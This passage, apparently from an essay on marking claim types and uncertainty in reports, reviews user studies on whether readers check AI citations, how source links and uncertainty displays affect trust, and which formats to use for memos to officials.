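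This complicates the advice on reporting an agency's position. "The Bureau believes that the rule covers subsidiaries" might make a language model less likely to adopt the Bureau's view than "according to the Bureau" would. But it could lead a human reader to think coverage is a matter of taste, although a court could settle it. If no court has ruled, "The Bureau's position is that the rule covers subsidiaries; no court has ruled on this" avoids "believes" without implying that the question is settled.

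The label "inference" might have a similar side effect. A forecast about chip supplies is uncertain, but it will turn out right or wrong. Writers can make this clear by stating what would settle the question and when.

### Do readers check the sources?

Most readers don't use the marks. In a user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates on references of any AI system tested, at about 22% and 12%. Participants were still satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references.

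Professional readers may not be much more careful. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers about citations in academic papers. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but a reviewer's job includes judging whether a paper's evidence is sound.

The public is similarly inconsistent. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 to 75 and used the speed of their answers to capture instinctive views. By that measure, 64% agreed that it is important to watch for errors in AI content, but only 38% said they would question an AI summary. Just over a third of all respondents, and half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

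The EBU's report on AI assistants cites the same result but words it as just over a third who "completely trust" AI to do this. The survey's own report uses only "trust", which is safer to quote. A broader six-country survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), describes trust in AI search answers as "moderate and conditional".

People care about the distinction the marks are meant to show. In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 81% said that opinion presented as fact would have a major impact on their trust in an AI summary, and 84% said the same of factual errors. After people learned that summaries may contain mistakes, the share who said they instinctively did not trust AI to summarise the news rose by 11 points. But according to the survey report, some people went back to skimming when a later summary looked tidy and cited familiar names.

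### Clutter, habit and false authority

One objection is that marks clutter the text. A tag after every sentence makes a paper tiring to read, and explaining each tag makes it longer. The extra length could also mislead readers. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The writer can save space by marking whole sections, for example by putting all recommendations under one heading. But a sentence copied out of its section loses its mark, much as Kent's tables could lose their warnings. The writer can also mark by exception, stating that every unmarked sentence reports a cited source and marking only the rest. That statement is useful only if someone has checked the whole draft. Otherwise it encourages the same mistake people made with unlabelled headlines.

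Short marks may also preserve more trust than detailed ones but prompt less checking. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no notice about AI use, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice lowered trust. Both notices led people to check sources more, especially the detailed one. The notices described how journalists had used AI, not the status of claims, but the result is a reason not to choose a format just because readers trust it.

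A second objection is that readers learn to ignore marks they see constantly. Li and Aral's experiment offers some support for this. People with reference links spent noticeably longer than other groups on the first three answers, but the difference later shrank. If the novelty of a link can fade within nine short answers, a "probably" in every paragraph is unlikely to keep readers' attention. The best reply is to remove hedges that don't distinguish one claim from another and to make the rest specific, for example by writing "based on one company's forecast" instead of "this is uncertain", so that each hedge gives the reader new information.

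The most serious objection is that a label can make a wrong claim more credible. The label "empirical finding" suggests that somebody has checked the claim, and faulty links did not reduce trust. The BBC reports from internal research that people are more likely to trust an AI answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. Errors may also harm the cited source. According to the EBU, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

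Writers can help ordinary readers more by naming the source and its limits in the sentence itself than by linking every label to the passage that supports it, which is the usual suggestion. Links make a false label easier to expose, but so few people click them that they mainly help an editor or an opponent who is already looking for mistakes. Naming the source matters because a fluent answer can rest on poor sources. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed a government-funded service that answered questions about the EU before a national referendum. They objected to at least one source in over a third of the web-search answers they checked, and the quality of an answer was not a guide to whether its sources were trustworthy.

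Citations may affect readers' trust in recommendations less than their trust in factual claims. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that showing sources increased trust in answers to factual or technical questions, but that people largely ignored sources when the question was subjective. Readers are therefore unlikely to learn much about a proposal from a footnote. They need to see the reasons for it and who is making it.

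### Choosing a format

Villavicencio and colleagues compared formats for marking uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words. People could also search the web and open links.

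Shading made people agree with the AI more often. Neither kind of score did, but both made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step also led people to check less outside the AI's answer. None of the formats reliably made people more accurate.

The result for steps is worrying because, of the three kinds of mark, step scores are the most like labels on individual claims. Readers may take detailed marks as a sign that the checking has been done. However, the step scores appeared in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer. The other groups didn't see this diagram, so it may have caused the effect. The shading showed how low a probability the model had assigned to each word, which is a poor guide to whether a claim is true.

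| Format | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words of doubt in the text | Steyvers and colleagues | Better judgement of answers when wording matched confidence, but no better decisions |
| Shading on single words | Villavicencio and colleagues | More agreement with the AI |
| Score for each step | Villavicencio and colleagues | Less outside checking |
| Highlighted statements | Li and Aral | Less trust, mainly when only doubts were highlighted |
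| Source links | Li and Aral | Slightly more trust, even with a faulty link |
| Claim-type tags | None found | Unknown |
| Separate sections for findings and recommendations | None found | Unknown |

On this evidence, a sensible default is to put recommendations in their own section and to express the other marks in words, giving the date and jurisdiction for a law, the source for a finding, and the missing evidence for an inference. Tags could stay in the editor's copy for checking the draft. But this combination is a guess, because the experiments mostly varied one cue at a time, while real conversations mix several, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

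An experiment with officials could settle much of this. Researchers would give each group the same memo, including a few planted errors, in a different format and let them open the sources. They would ask the officials which rules already bind companies and which conclusions are the writer's own, and record which claims the officials checked before making a decision. Asking how much officials trusted the memo overall would be less useful, because a good format should lower trust only in the planted errors.
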